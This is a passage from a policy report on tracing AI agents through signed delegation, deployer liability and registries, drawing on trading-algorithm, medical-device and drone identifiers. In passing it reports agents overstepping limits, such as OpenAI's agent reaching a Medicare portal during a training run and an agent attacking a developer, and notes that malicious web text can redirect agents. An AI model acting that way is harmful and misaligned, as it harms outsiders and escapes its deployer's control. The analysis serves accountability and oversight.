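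South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way to record delegations that outsiders can check. They extend OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets people give one app access to their data in another, and OpenID Connect, which adds proof of who logged in. The scheme uses three digital tokens. The first identifies the user, the second identifies the agent, and the third is a delegation that the user signs:

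delegation = sign(user's key, hash of user token + hash of agent token + scope + expiry time)

On Monday morning the trainee might sign a delegation that lets the refund agent pay up to £50 per order until six o'clock. The agent shows it to the payment service, which checks the signature, the time and the amount before it pays. The delegation contains hashes of the other two tokens, so nobody can attach it to a different user or agent without detection.

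The scope of an agent's authority is the hard part to record. South and colleagues distinguish the tasks an agent may do from the resources it may use. Ordinary software can reliably enforce a rule about resources, such as read-only access to a folder. It can't enforce "don't be too generous with refunds", and the researchers consider such plain-language limits too unreliable to use alone. They suggest that a language model translate the user's wording into strict rules for the user to review, but concede that the user may miss a mistake. An investigator would therefore want the log to contain both the original wording and the translated rule.

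Suppose the agent pays out £4,000 after the trainee told it to refund no more than £50. If the signed limit was £50, the payment service either didn't check it or checked it badly. If the signed limit was £5,000, the trainee approved an incorrect translation, and the agent also ignored its instructions. Without the signed record, the shop and the payment service could each blame the other.

The record could also matter in court. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a business can be responsible for acts an outsider reasonably believed it had authorised, even if it hadn't. A payment service that had received a signed £50 limit could hardly claim it believed £4,000 was authorised. South and colleagues also cite a uniform law on electronic transactions, adopted by 49 US states. Under this law, if two parties agree on a security procedure and one doesn't follow it, the other may be able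 to avoid the effects of an error the procedure would have caught.

A valid signature doesn't show that the trainee had the authority to approve £5,000. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking an agent's authority against the same company record that governs human staff, including limits on the total amount paid. With only a limit on each payment, the agent could make a hundred refunds of £49.

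Delegation also gets harder to prove when agents pass work to other agents. *AI Identity* (2026) finds that OAuth works well for one step, from a user to an agent, but that no system in production can prove which person authorised an act at the third or fourth step. *HDP* (2026) proposes a token that first records the person and the scope of what they authorised, and to which each agent in the chain adds a signed record. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys other designs, which use cryptography to prevent agents from passing on permissions they did not receive.

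A thief who steals one company's key could falsely claim that another company had delegated a task to the first. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) compares three ways of recording delegation and finds that only one prevents this, because it requires both companies to sign. The paper also notes that a permission records what someone allowed when they issued it, and may not be tied to what the agent later produced. Malicious text on a web page can redirect an agent after the agent has passed every check.

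Signed delegation would have barely helped the courier, because the shop had allowed its agent to read the tracking page and each of the thousands of requests was within that scope. A limit on the number of requests would have helped if someone had thought to set one beforehand.

### How naming the deployer helps to settle liability

The case for naming a deployer runs in five steps.

1. An agent isn't a legal entity and can't pay damages, so the courier needs a person or company to claim against.
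2. The courier has to identify that party before it can negotiate or, in most cases, sue.
3. The deployer is usually a sensible party to approach first.
4. The entry is good evidence of who the deployer was that night.
5. The deployer can identify the other parties that may share the blame.

Naming the deployer makes it easier to bring a dispute before the right parties, but doesn't imply that the deployer should lose.

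The first two steps are hard to dispute, although some courts can order a cloud company to reveal a customer's name. One lost night of business may not justify the legal costs of seeking such an order.

The third has some support. South and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, and lost. However, that customer was already dealing with the airline, whereas the courier has no relationship with the shop's agent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 no major jurisdiction had passed a law directly on liability for agents' autonomous acts. It advises companies to assume that the deployer will be liable unless a contract provides otherwise, but as a technical guide it doesn't settle the law. Developers can face claims too. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Maran, Gealy and Bisconti, 2026) lists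 the revised Product Liability Directive among the laws that apply to companies that provide agents.

The fourth step is the weakest because deployers write their own entries and someone may be using a stolen key. A court should treat the entry as a starting point that the named party can challenge.

Colorado's law is an example of what can happen after the fifth step. In discrimination cases, it divides fault between developer and deployer according to how much each contributed. The developer is liable only for uses that it intended, advertised, configured or agreed to in a contract. In a dispute over a hiring agent, a dated record of the configuration could show whether the employer had changed the agent's purpose. Developers and deployers must keep relevant records for at least three years. A rejected applicant can also ask the employer for the system's name, developer and version number,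 if it has one. This is close to a right to trace, but the applicant must already know who the deployer is.

### If the named party lacked control

A small shop may have little control over its agent's behaviour, because it can't inspect the model and may not know how the retry function works. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that software companies have sometimes pushed risk management onto their customers, which works badly when those customers lack practical control. They also describe an Anthropic agent that ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters. It lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Users could easily manipulate it, so knowing who deployed it would explain little of what went wrong.

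This is a good reason not to make the named party pay automatically, but a weak reason to leave it out of the registry. The shop could still have stopped the agent, which is what the courier wanted first. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al.) similarly argues that linking an agent to a legal entity can help even if that entity isn't fully responsible for the agent's acts.

Claimants may still pursue the shop because its name is the easiest to find. The entry can reduce this risk by recording who can change the model, the instructions and the tools, so that a claimant sees at once that the shop controlled only some of them. The shop can still end up paying for the developer's conduct if the developer's contract makes customers promise to cover its losses. Colorado's law voids many such promises in discrimination cases, so that neither side can shift the damages for its own conduct onto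 the other.

### Whether an entry admits fault

A law that creates an agent registry could state that an entry is evidence of who deployed an agent and when, but not an admission that the agent was faulty or its deployer careless. Without that statement, a deployer's lawyer might advise against registering, for fear that a court would treat the entry as an admission of fault. Britain's vehicle registration certificate carries a similar disclaimer, which warns that it is not proof of ownership.

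Updates need similar protection. If the shop restores the retry limit after the flood, the courier's lawyer could present the new version as proof that using the old one was negligent, so the shop might delay the repair. Under an existing rule in US federal courts, a claimant can't use a safety measure taken after an accident to prove negligence, but the court may admit it to prove who controlled the thing that caused the harm, if that is disputed.

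These protections wouldn't keep the entry's contents out of court. Settings 42 would still show that the shop had removed the limit three days before the flood, and a judge could find that careless. But the shop's own files would contain the same fact, and a court could order the shop to produce them.

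## How trading algorithms, medical devices and drones are traced

Regulators in finance, medicine and aviation already attach identifiers to trading algorithms, medical devices and drones. One of the main reasons is to trace them after something goes wrong, whereas public registers of government algorithms had other purposes. The medical device and drone schemes have run long enough to produce evidence of how well they work.

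### Trading algorithms

Under the technical standards of MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, investment firms must report their trades to their regulator, and two fields in the report concern algorithms. Field 57 identifies the person or algorithm within the firm that decided to buy or sell, according to *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, the copy of the rule published by the FCA, the British regulator. Field 59 identifies the person or algorithm that chose where to send the order, which other firms to pass it to, or the conditions for carrying it out, according to the article reproduced by Better Regulation, a legal information service.

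Suppose one program at an investment firm decides to buy 10,000 shares in a brewery, and another splits the purchase into fifty orders and picks the exchanges. The report might identify the first program as "VALUE-12" in field 57 and the second as "SPLIT-3" in field 59. If the fifty orders disrupt the market, the regulator can use field 59 to identify which program to ask about.

Agent logs could use the same separation. Suppose one agent decides that a customer deserves a refund and another makes the payment. If the refund was wrong, a log that records only the paying agent omits the agent that probably made the mistake.

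Firms make up these codes themselves. The standards require a separate code for each set of program code or trading strategy but create no central list, so a regulator who sees VALUE-12 has to ask the firm what it was. Another EU rule requires someone designated by the firm's senior management to authorise the launch and every substantial update of a trading algorithm, so a firm that complies should have a history of its changes. But if the firm updated the program and kept the same identifying code, the trade reports would not show the change.

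Field 57 applies only when the firm trades for itself or manages a client's money at its own discretion. If a customer writes a trading program and sends its orders to a broker, the customer has made the decision outside the firm, so the broker doesn't name the program in that field.

India's securities regulator, SEBI, set rules for retail investors who use trading algorithms in *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (February 2025). Each algorithmic order must carry an identifier issued by the stock exchange, which must also approve the algorithm and any later change to it. The broker is responsible for the arrangement, and a company that sells algorithms to the broker's customers acts as the broker's agent. This avoids the confusion Dutch auditors found over whether the buyer or the supplier should register an algorithm. People who write their own algorithms must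 register them through their broker only if they send orders faster than a set rate.

The National Stock Exchange of India (NSE) can check part of the identifier automatically. Its table lists, for each platform or order type, whether algorithms are allowed, which digits the order number must contain, and what checks apply. NSE defined the digits in April 2025 and revised them at least twice, partly to cover orders that arrive through a customer's own software connection.

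SEBI also postponed the start date from 1 August 2025 to 1 October after brokers and algorithm vendors objected. On 30 September, it extended the timeline again (SEBI, 2025). These firms were established, licensed businesses with a single regulator, so a registry covering thousands of shops and private individuals should allow more time.

The trading rules are good evidence that a regulator can require an identifier on every automated act, even at very high volumes. They are much weaker evidence that the identifiers are accurate or help to solve cases, because requiring a code doesn't show how carefully firms fill it in.

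### Medical devices

A unique device identifier (UDI) is a code on a medical device's label that both people and scanners can read. According to NESTcc, a US organisation that works on device safety data, one part identifies the manufacturer and model, and the other gives the lot number, serial number, expiry date or manufacturing date, where the device has them. If a manufacturer discovers bad batteries in one lot of pacemakers, hospitals can look for only the pacemakers from that lot.

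The US rule on unique device identifiers (UDIs) dates from 2013. It also requires manufacturers to send details of each model to a public database run by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA separately collects reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, and receives more than two million a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*. A UDI on a report would let an investigator identify the model, and often the lot.

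The FDA's *Device Adverse Event Overview* says that some reports lack unique device identifier (UDI) data, that nobody has validated the data in the others, and that the public sees only a redacted version of the identifier.

The best recent figures on how many adverse incident reports include a unique device identifier (UDI) come from Daniels (2026), *Is the GMDN a useful tool to analyse adverse incident data?*, a blog post from the agency that maintains a standard list of names for device types. Of 2.88 million reports from 2025, probably about 31 percent had a UDI, but the post's wording is ambiguous. Daniels "filtered out" 1.9 million reports with a completed UDI field and analysed the remaining 900,000 or so, which read literally means that 66 percent had a UDI. However, Daniels then matched the remaining reports to the FDA's device database, which would normally require a UDI, so it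 seems more likely that the 900,000 were the reports that had one.

Better reporting also wouldn't solve the problem of one product appearing under several UDIs. In the analysis, insulin pumps with one kind of dosing software had 136,219 reports, compared with 763 for pumps with another kind. Daniels doesn't say how many pumps of each kind were in use, so the first kind isn't necessarily more dangerous. A single product accounted for the vast majority of the first kind's reports, and it appeared under several UDIs. Anyone who counted by UDI would have split that product's reports into smaller groups and might have missed the pattern.

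Researchers who study these reports often identify devices without using the UDI. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* searched for reports by manufacturer and device name. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* linked the reports to the device database through product codes, which many products of the same type share. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined 943 reports on AI-enabled devices and found that completeness varied considerably across four other important fields.

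Part of the problem is that hospitals rarely copy the unique device identifier (UDI) from the label into their records. In 2024 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that it was harder to identify the devices patients had because UDIs were little used in health records and billing claims. ICIJ's *US government audit identifies challenges in FDA's monitoring of medical devices* reports that the FDA took nearly ten years to get UDIs onto most types of device, but that hospitals and insurers rarely recorded them and blamed the administrative burden.

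South Korea requires hospitals to document the unique device identifiers of implants, but these don't routinely reach the standardised data that researchers use. *Exploring the Possibility of Medical Device Surveillance in Patients on Peritoneal Dialysis* could therefore identify a device as a dialysis catheter, but not its product or lot.

Reports can also arrive late. A study of more than 4.4 million manufacturer reports found that 71 percent reached the FDA within the required 30 days, according to Physician's Weekly. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4 percent of those on high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9 percent of those on low-risk devices, according to BMJ Group. By the time a late report about an agent arrives, the agent's logs may have been deleted, whereas a device such as a pacemaker still exists.

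### Drones

In the United States, most drones must broadcast an identifier by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth while they fly, under a system called Remote ID. The broadcast also includes the drone's position, speed and altitude, the time, and the location of either the operator or the take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable receiver can pick it up. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) keeps the register that links the identifier to an owner, and generally doesn't make owners' details public, according to GAO's *Drones* (2024). Very light drones flown for fun and flights in certain designated areas are exempt.

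Drone operators had to comply with the FAA's Remote ID rule from September 2023, though the agency promised leniency until 16 March 2024. About thirteen months after that date, the share of registrations with Remote ID equipment was still low. The figures below come from ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study by an FAA-funded university group.

| Type of registration | Total | With Remote ID equipment | Share |
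|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 415,095 | 207,665 | 50% |
| Recreational | 456,169 | 139,166 | 31% |
| Both | 871,264 | 346,831 | 40% |

Some of the other drones may have been unused or flown only where they didn't need the equipment. But the table doesn't include owners who never registered.

Even a drone with Remote ID equipment may be hard to match to its owner. In December 2025 the aviation lawyer Jonathan Rupprecht checked 7,459 registered drones from four manufacturers. Rupprecht Law reports that 4,630 had a serial number that didn't fit the manufacturer's approved Remote ID format. Only 18 of these were registered with the number of an add-on transmitter, so the other 4,612, or 62 percent of all the drones checked, appeared not to comply. Rupprecht suspects that many owners entered the number of the airframe. If such a drone broadcast a different number, police who looked up that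 number would find no registration.

This lawyer's count covers only one of the FAA's two registration systems and four manufacturers that Rupprecht deals with regularly, so the 62 percent doesn't apply to drones in general. But it shows how easily a registry can fill up with identifiers that nobody has compared with the ones in use.

Drones' remote identification signals also have limited range. ASSURE puts it at about ten miles or less and notes that there is no shared network of receivers. *Field Evaluation of Remote Identification Broadcast Performance* tested add-on transmitters and found that signals dropped out well short of the advertised distances, although every device met the technical standard.

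Remote ID can still help when a receiver is in the right place. ASSURE's sensors recorded the path and altitude of a drone that crashed into the Salesforce Tower in Indianapolis.

### Police access to drone records

GAO found that police could make little use of Remote ID when it became compulsory. The tribal, state and local forces GAO contacted knew little about it and had received no FAA guidance on using it. An officer who had picked up a drone's number had to ask one of 25 FAA agents for the owner's details. These agents covered the whole country and had other duties, such as helping with smuggling cases. They typically replied within 48 hours, while most of the flights ASSURE recorded lasted less than 35 minutes.

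All seven law enforcement agencies GAO asked said the delay would significantly slow their response. GAO's sample was too small to represent every police force, but the tool was missing nationwide. Local police still couldn't access the owner database themselves during the wave of unexplained drone sightings over the US Northeast in late 2024, according to Fox News' *Mystery drones could be identified faster using new detection tool*.

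The FAA has since built a lookup tool called DiSCVR. An officer can enter a Remote ID number or mark an area on a map to get the registered owner's name, phone number and address, according to Autonomy Global's *DiSCVR*. In January 2026, 22 months after the period of leniency ended, the FAA showed GAO that the tool existed. The Department of Justice chose not to take part in it. The Department of Homeland Security was also developing an app for the police, which it had expected to finish by August 2025. GAO still lists its recommendation on that app as open.

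Most police forces still don't have direct access to DiSCVR. They ask a partner at Homeland Security or an FAA agent to search it for them, and a force that wants its own login needs a sponsor and approval. The FAA says the tool's main benefit is ruling drones out of an investigation. It also warns that finding no record doesn't mean a flight was illegal, since some drones don't need to be registered.

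### What happens when an identifier is missing

Each of these systems keeps an identifier with the act or object and records the identifier's meaning separately. The systems differ in what happens when someone leaves the identifier out.

| System | Where the identifier appears | Who holds the details | If the identifier is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU trade reports | Fields 57 and 59 | The investment firm | The regulator can query the report after the trade |
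| Retail algorithms in India | The order itself | The stock exchange | The exchange can refuse the order |
| Medical devices | The label, and ideally the incident report | The FDA for the model, the manufacturer for the lot | The FDA still receives the report |
| Drones | A radio broadcast | The FAA | The drone can still take off |

The poor figures for devices and drones come from systems in which nobody rejects anything without an identifier. This suggests that rejecting things without identifiers matters more than legally requiring identifiers, though this is only a plausible guess without comparable figures for trading orders. The check also has to happen at the right point. Even if a hospital refused to buy unlabelled pacemakers, its report of a pacemaker failure could still omit the UDI.

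All these systems keep some information from the public. Trade reports go to regulators, the FDA redacts identifiers in incident reports, and the FAA withholds owners' details. This protects privacy and business secrets, but it can also hinder tracing. In RAPS (2020), a news report on device regulation, a former FDA analyst calls on the agency to require a UDI on every incident report and to stop redacting it. The drone system's arrangement is more useful for agents because a bystander can collect a drone's number without permission and needs authority only to get the owner's name.

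### Where the comparison with agents fails

A factory makes each drone separately and can give it its own number. But anyone with an agent's files can copy the agent in seconds, and a copy that includes the signing key can pass for the original. Software can assign a new number whenever a copy starts, provided whoever made the copy leaves that feature on.

Lot numbers are a better precedent for tracing agents than serial numbers are. Every agent running a faulty model version can have the same fault, just as every pacemaker in a bad lot can have the same weak battery. Tracing by version is all the more valuable because a faulty version can be copied to thousands of deployers in a day.

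Frequent changes are a problem especially for the Indian approach. If 3,000 of the courier's customers each changed their refund agent once a week, an authority that had to approve every change would receive 156,000 requests a year from one courier's customers. The EU's approach is more practical because each firm authorises its own updates and keeps the records. But a trading firm usually controls the algorithm it runs, while a shop's model supplier can change the model without asking the shop.

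The most serious difference is that agents lack a checkpoint. An order for shares must go through a broker and an exchange, which know their customers and can reject it. An agent can open the courier's tracking page without anyone's approval, much as a drone can take off without it. Payment services could act as checkpoints for refunds, but requests to a tracking page don't go through them.

Results from a registry for agents on the open web should therefore be closer to those for drones than to whatever stock exchanges achieve. In the invented tracing example, lowering registration from 60 percent to the 40 percent in the drone table would cut the traceable acts from 329 to 219 in 1,000. Even 219 may be too high, because the drone figure leaves out everyone who never registered.

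Agents are easier to trace than drones in one way. A drone's broadcast is lost unless a receiver is in range, but web servers commonly log the requests they receive, so the courier could still look up a signed request weeks later.

### Lessons for an agent registry

Rupprecht proposes that officials check a drone's Remote ID number before they approve the drone, because leaving the check to operators produced almost no registrations with an add-on transmitter. An agent registry could do this automatically. Before accepting the shop's entry, it would require a signed test request from the agent and compare the identifier in that request with the one on the form, so a shop that had copied the wrong number would find out within seconds.

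The lookup tool should be ready on the day registration becomes compulsory. American drone owners had to broadcast an identifying number for almost two years before the police had a quick way to use it. A courier whose website is being flooded with traffic has even less time than a police force and probably has no contact at the authority, so the tool needs to let ordinary victims message the deployer immediately.

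Incident report forms should have a required field for the agent's identifier that accepts "none found", so that victims of unidentified agents can still report. Hospitals have complained about paperwork, which is a reason to have software fill in this field wherever possible. The courier's server, for example, could copy the identifiers from the night's requests into the form.

The registry also needs a way to group identifiers that belong to the same product. An agent sold under different brand names would be like the insulin pump with several UDIs. If each brand had separate, unlinked entries, a fault in the shared software could look like several unrelated accidents.

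The modest aim the FAA describes for its tool is also realistic for agents. If 40 agents visited the tracking page on the night of the flood, and 39 had valid identifiers and made a normal number of requests, the courier could set those 39 aside and investigate only the last one, though it might still be anonymous.

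## Who would have to register and who could see the records

A registration law would have to specify which agents it covers, because they range from a program that sorts one person's photos to one that spends a company's money. American drone rules could start from a simple definition because drones are easy to recognize.

### Which agents to include

In one invented case, a hobbyist uses free software at home to run an agent that reads programming forums and sometimes posts replies. In another, a company has 10,000 internal agents that summarise documents and update records, and about 200 of these agents can also send email or web requests to outsiders.

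| Scope | Hobbyist's agent | Company's 10,000 agents | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents | Included | All included | Many deployers would ignore the rule |
| Agents above a risk threshold | Probably left out | A few included | Agents that looked harmless |
| Agents that can act on third parties | Included | About 200 included | Harm inside the deployer's own systems |
| Public-sector agents only | Left out | Left out | All private agents |

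Registering every agent is the easiest rule to state. The company would need fewer entries than it has agents, because agents with the same setup can share one. But most of those entries would describe agents that can't reach anyone outside the company. The hobbyist would also have to register before trying out an agent for an afternoon, and nobody could enforce that.

New York bases its risk threshold on the computing power used to train a model and the developer's revenue, while EU law mostly uses the system's purpose. A threshold based on permissions, such as the ability to spend more than £1,000, would suit tracing better. But the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh needed only a GitHub account and a blog, so it would probably have fallen below any such threshold.

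The best definition for tracing covers agents that can act on third parties, because outsiders can't look up whose agent it was. It has to include reading as well as writing, since the refund agent took down the courier's page just by requesting it. It should also depend on what the agent can technically reach, whatever its deployer intends, because OpenAI's agent was on an internal training run when it got into the Medicare portal. Under this definition, the company could keep 9,800 agents out of the registry by blocking all their outside connections except the one to the model, and this would also make the agents safer.

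A registry of public-sector agents would be the easiest to enforce and could serve as a trial, but it would not include either of the test cases or the refund agent.

Chan and colleagues are similarly cautious in *IDs for AI Systems*. They doubt that a universal requirement for identifiers is justified and recommend limited experiments.

### What the law requires outside the EU

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), it covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and developers of such models must register if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars these developers from developing, deploying or operating such a model in the state without a current disclosure statement.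 They must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially.

The duty falls on the developer, so a shop that runs its refund agent on one of these models doesn't have to file anything. The Act also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These include losing control of a model in a way that causes death or injury, but not minor failures such as a courier's broken tracking page.

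California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and Illinois's SB 315 starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The California law requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These duties also fall on the developers of the largest models and would not produce a list of deployed agents.

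Since 2022, China's provisions on recommendation algorithms have required online services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to file with the internet regulator within ten working days of launch. The provider must give its name, the form and field of the service, and the type of algorithm, and submit a self-assessment. It must then display its filing number on its website or app. The 2023 interim measures on generative AI extend this duty to services such as public chatbots, but exempt organisations that don't offer the technology to the public in China, so a company's internal agents would be exempt. The filing number identifies a whole service, which may have millions of users.

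The most detailed proposal for an agent registry is the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that US Senator Warner's office published in June 2026. It would let people choose an agent to act for them on large online platforms, those with more than 50 million US customers. The agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, before the agent could use the interfaces that the Act would require these platforms to open. "Provider" includes a person who runs an agent only for themselves, so the hobbyist would have to register if their agent used such an interface. The refund agent would need an entry to read the courier's page only if the courier counted as a large platform.

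The draft would register the company behind a commercial product, not each customer's agent. Only entries for people who run their own agents would describe a deployment. Other accounts of the bill suggest that it might go further. CyberScoop reports that providers would have to link each agent to the identity of its human operator, which would let investigators trace an agent from its provider to its deployer. DLA Piper (2026) writes that the registry would "track designations", which could mean recording which users had chosen which agents. Davis Wright Tremaine's (2026) summary of the introduced bill, S. 5051, describes a registration system for providers who certify that they meet the bill's duties.

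Two details of the draft would weaken tracing. The FTC could allow providers to register by vouching for themselves, and it or an approved certifier would have up to 180 days to evaluate the registration. The agent would have to keep real-time records of its actions, except any records the user had told it to delete, so a fraudster could order it to erase the evidence.

A separate bill in the House of Representatives, the Stop Rogue AI Act, followed the attack on Hugging Face. It would set national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents inside government and corporate networks, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). Those standards could lead the company to keep a proper list of its 10,000 agents, but they wouldn't by themselves give outsiders a place to look up an agent.

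Australia's response to the Medicare breach has focused on reporting. In November 2026 the government announced a dedicated AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's review of the breach, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, had found that OpenAI disclosed it too slowly and through an inadequate channel, and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. The government accepted this recommendation, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that there was still no reporting rule or start date.

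A reporting duty would help in a case like the Medicare breach, because only OpenAI knew about the breach for most of the delay. It would help the courier less, because the courier knows about the flood before the shop does.

The American state laws and the Chinese filing rules register developers or services, not deployments in general. Estonia's proposed agent code, which links an agent to a person, comes closest to a register of deployments.

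### Who would keep the records

A state could run one registry for all agents. The courier could then search it at any hour, without first working out which company's platform the agent ran on. The state could check each deployer against the official company register, penalise false entries and keep the records after a deployer or platform closed. The state would also have no commercial reason to protect a customer. The main difficulty is getting deployers to register and keep their entries up to date.

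Alternatively, platforms and industry bodies could keep registries and answer lawful requests. A company that hosts agents already knows which account runs each one, and often its model version and tools. It could create and update entries automatically, so its registry could cover nearly all the agents it hosts. Registries could share entries without being merged. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Agent registries could use a similar channel.

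The weakness of platform registries is agents that people run themselves. Suppose platforms have entries for 95 percent of the harmful acts by agents they host, but only 10 percent of those by self-run agents. If *s* is the share of harmful acts that come from self-run agents, then:

share of acts with an entry = 0.95 × (1 − s) + 0.10 × s

If self-run agents cause 30 percent of harmful acts, the platforms would have entries for about 70 percent of all harmful acts. If self-run agents cause 70 percent, the platforms would have entries for only about 36 percent. A state registry that reached 40 percent, as Remote ID did among registered drones, would do better than the platforms only if self-run agents caused more than about 65 percent of harmful acts. The inputs are invented, but they show that the answer depends on the share of harmful acts caused by self-run agents, which nobody has measured.

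Platforms also have a conflict of interest, since they may not want to expose a valuable customer or their own mistakes. To limit this problem among the private bodies that could certify agents, Warner's draft would bar the FTC from recognising a certifier that got most of its revenue from any one provider or large platform. But a certifier with fifty paying clients would pass this test and still have a reason to be lenient with all of them.

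The third design has no registry, and the law would instead require every deployer to keep the same records and produce them on a lawful request. This is the cheapest option and the best for privacy, because no official or company would hold a list of everyone's agents, and most records would never leave the deployer. It could work well if each agent's signed requests included the deployer's web domain, so that the courier would know whom to ask. EU trading rules already leave the details of each algorithm with the investment firm.

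However, this approach depends most on the deployer's honesty and competence. The Scottish Government couldn't say at reasonable cost which AI tools it used, even though it had staff whose job was to answer such requests. A shop that had lost its records, or wanted to get rid of them, would be even less reliable. Regularly sending hashes of the records to an outside body would expose later changes, but that body would then be keeping a small registry.

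A combination looks better than any of the three. A state index could hold each agent's identifier, its deployer, a tested contact and the location of the remaining records. Platforms would fill in the index automatically for the agents they host and keep the detailed configurations themselves. People who run their own agents would use a short form. The courier would still have one place to look, and a thief who copied the index would not get the agents' full configurations.

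### Who could see each field

New York exempts its incident reports from the state's public records law, which protects sensitive details but prevents victims from looking up the reports. Warner's draft would make a different kind of report partly public. A platform that refuses an agent under its security standards would have to explain the refusal to the FTC, and the public could read the report with personal and business-sensitive information removed.

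An agent registry could set access for each field separately. The table shows one workable arrangement.

| Field | Public | Harmed party | Regulator | Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an identifier is valid | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A way to message the deployer | Yes, with the identifier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deployer's name, if an organisation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deployer's name, if a private person | No | After review of a claim | With a recorded reason | Yes |
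| Product and its developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exact model version | No | For the time of the act | Yes | Yes |
| Tools and permissions | No | Those involved in the act | Yes | Yes |
| Text of the instructions | No | No | On demand from the deployer | Yes, in private if necessary |
| Who keeps the logs, and for how long | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contents of the logs | No | Records of its own dealings | Relevant parts | Relevant parts |
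| Names of users | No | No | With a recorded reason | If the case requires them |

The public fields let a website check an agent and let anyone ask the agent's deployer to stop it. The exact model version is less suitable to publish, because an attacker who knew of a flaw in one version could search for every shop that used it. A regulator needs to be able to run the same search to warn those shops.

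A harmed party needs more, but the registry must be able to tell a victim from someone who is just curious. The courier could submit one of the signed requests from its server records. The signature would show that the agent had contacted the courier's website, and the registry could then release the version in force at that time and the names of the companies keeping the logs. But the signature wouldn't prove harm, because every forum the hobbyist's agent visited would have one, including a forum run by someone who wanted to harass the hobbyist. Registry staff should therefore review the claim before releasing a private person's name, and normally let that person object. Meanwhile, the victim could still send messages through the registry.

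The regulator's tier covers searches across many deployers, so it needs its own safeguards. The registry should record who made each search and why, and an outside body should check a sample. A court can order fuller disclosure because the deployer can argue against it before a judge. The court can also limit who reads a document, which matters when a competitor has brought the claim.

These tiers can't control what happens after disclosure. Chan and colleagues warn that anyone who obtains a user's identity may pass it on, deliberately or by accident. The best protection is to keep sensitive fields out of the registry unless investigators have a clear use for them.

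### Surveillance, cost and other objections

Registries could make surveillance easier, because an agent that shops, reads and writes for somebody reveals a great deal about that person. *IDs for AI Systems* compares identifiers to the cookies that let advertisers follow people across websites. It adds that the times and details in incident reports could reveal who a user is, and that governments could force deployers to name the users of particular systems. Once identifiers exist, there may be pressure to attach more information to them, which services could use to rank people and unfairly turn some away.

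Part of this has a technical solution. If an agent showed each website a different identifier, and only the registry could link them, websites couldn't combine their records. The registry also doesn't need to store what agents do. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues defend the ability to connect an agent to a legal person, but not necessarily a requirement to do so.

None of this protects a dissident whose own government runs the registry. In a country without independent courts, the case for a state registry of private agents is weak, and the government might also abuse a duty to keep records. Even in a country with good courts, the law should allow people to read public websites through an agent at ordinary speed without registering. This exception to the third-party rule would let some accidents go untraced, but a limit on the number of requests could keep them small.

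**Attacks on the registry.** Thieves who broke into a full registry could learn which agents can move money and which models they run on. The people who robbed Binance used one of its internal AI tools, and a list of such tools and their permissions would have made the theft easier. Splitting the records between platforms reduces what one break-in can reveal, but gives attackers more places to try, some with poor security. The small state index also reduces the risk, especially if the registry stores private people's names separately from their agents' details.

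**Trade secrets.** Suppliers may object to revealing how their agents work, but the registry needs only a hash of the instructions. They have weaker grounds to object to recording the product's name, the model version and the deployer. An agent's abilities are harder to record without exposing secrets, because a long list of tools may reveal how it works. Broad descriptions such as "can issue refunds up to £50" would usually be enough for an investigator at first.

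If each register record took four hours to write, the middle of the British range, separate records for the company's 10,000 agents would take 40,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 20 people. If the agents had 300 different setups, writing one record per setup would reduce this to 1,200 hours. If the law covered only the 200 agents that can reach outsiders, and they had 20 setups, the shared records would take 80 hours.

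A small shop has nobody to spare for even four hours of paperwork, but its supplier knows most of the answers. The supplier's software could fill in the form and leave the shop to confirm its name, contact and refund limit. New York makes large developers pay a "required share" when they file, presumably towards the cost of the office that regulates them. An agent registry could likewise charge large companies and be free for shops and hobbyists.

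**Evasion.** Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on a home computer and ignore the registry. Warner's draft includes people who run their own agents in its definition, but that doesn't help anyone find them. For deliberate attacks, evasion is the hardest objection to answer. Many self-run agents use rented servers, though, and the law could require hosting companies to identify their customers even if they don't know which models those customers run. For an agent on a home computer, the police would have to rely on network records and the other methods they use against human attackers.

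The registry could still help with accidents, but a government that expects it to stop skilled criminals will be disappointed.

### What could make people comply

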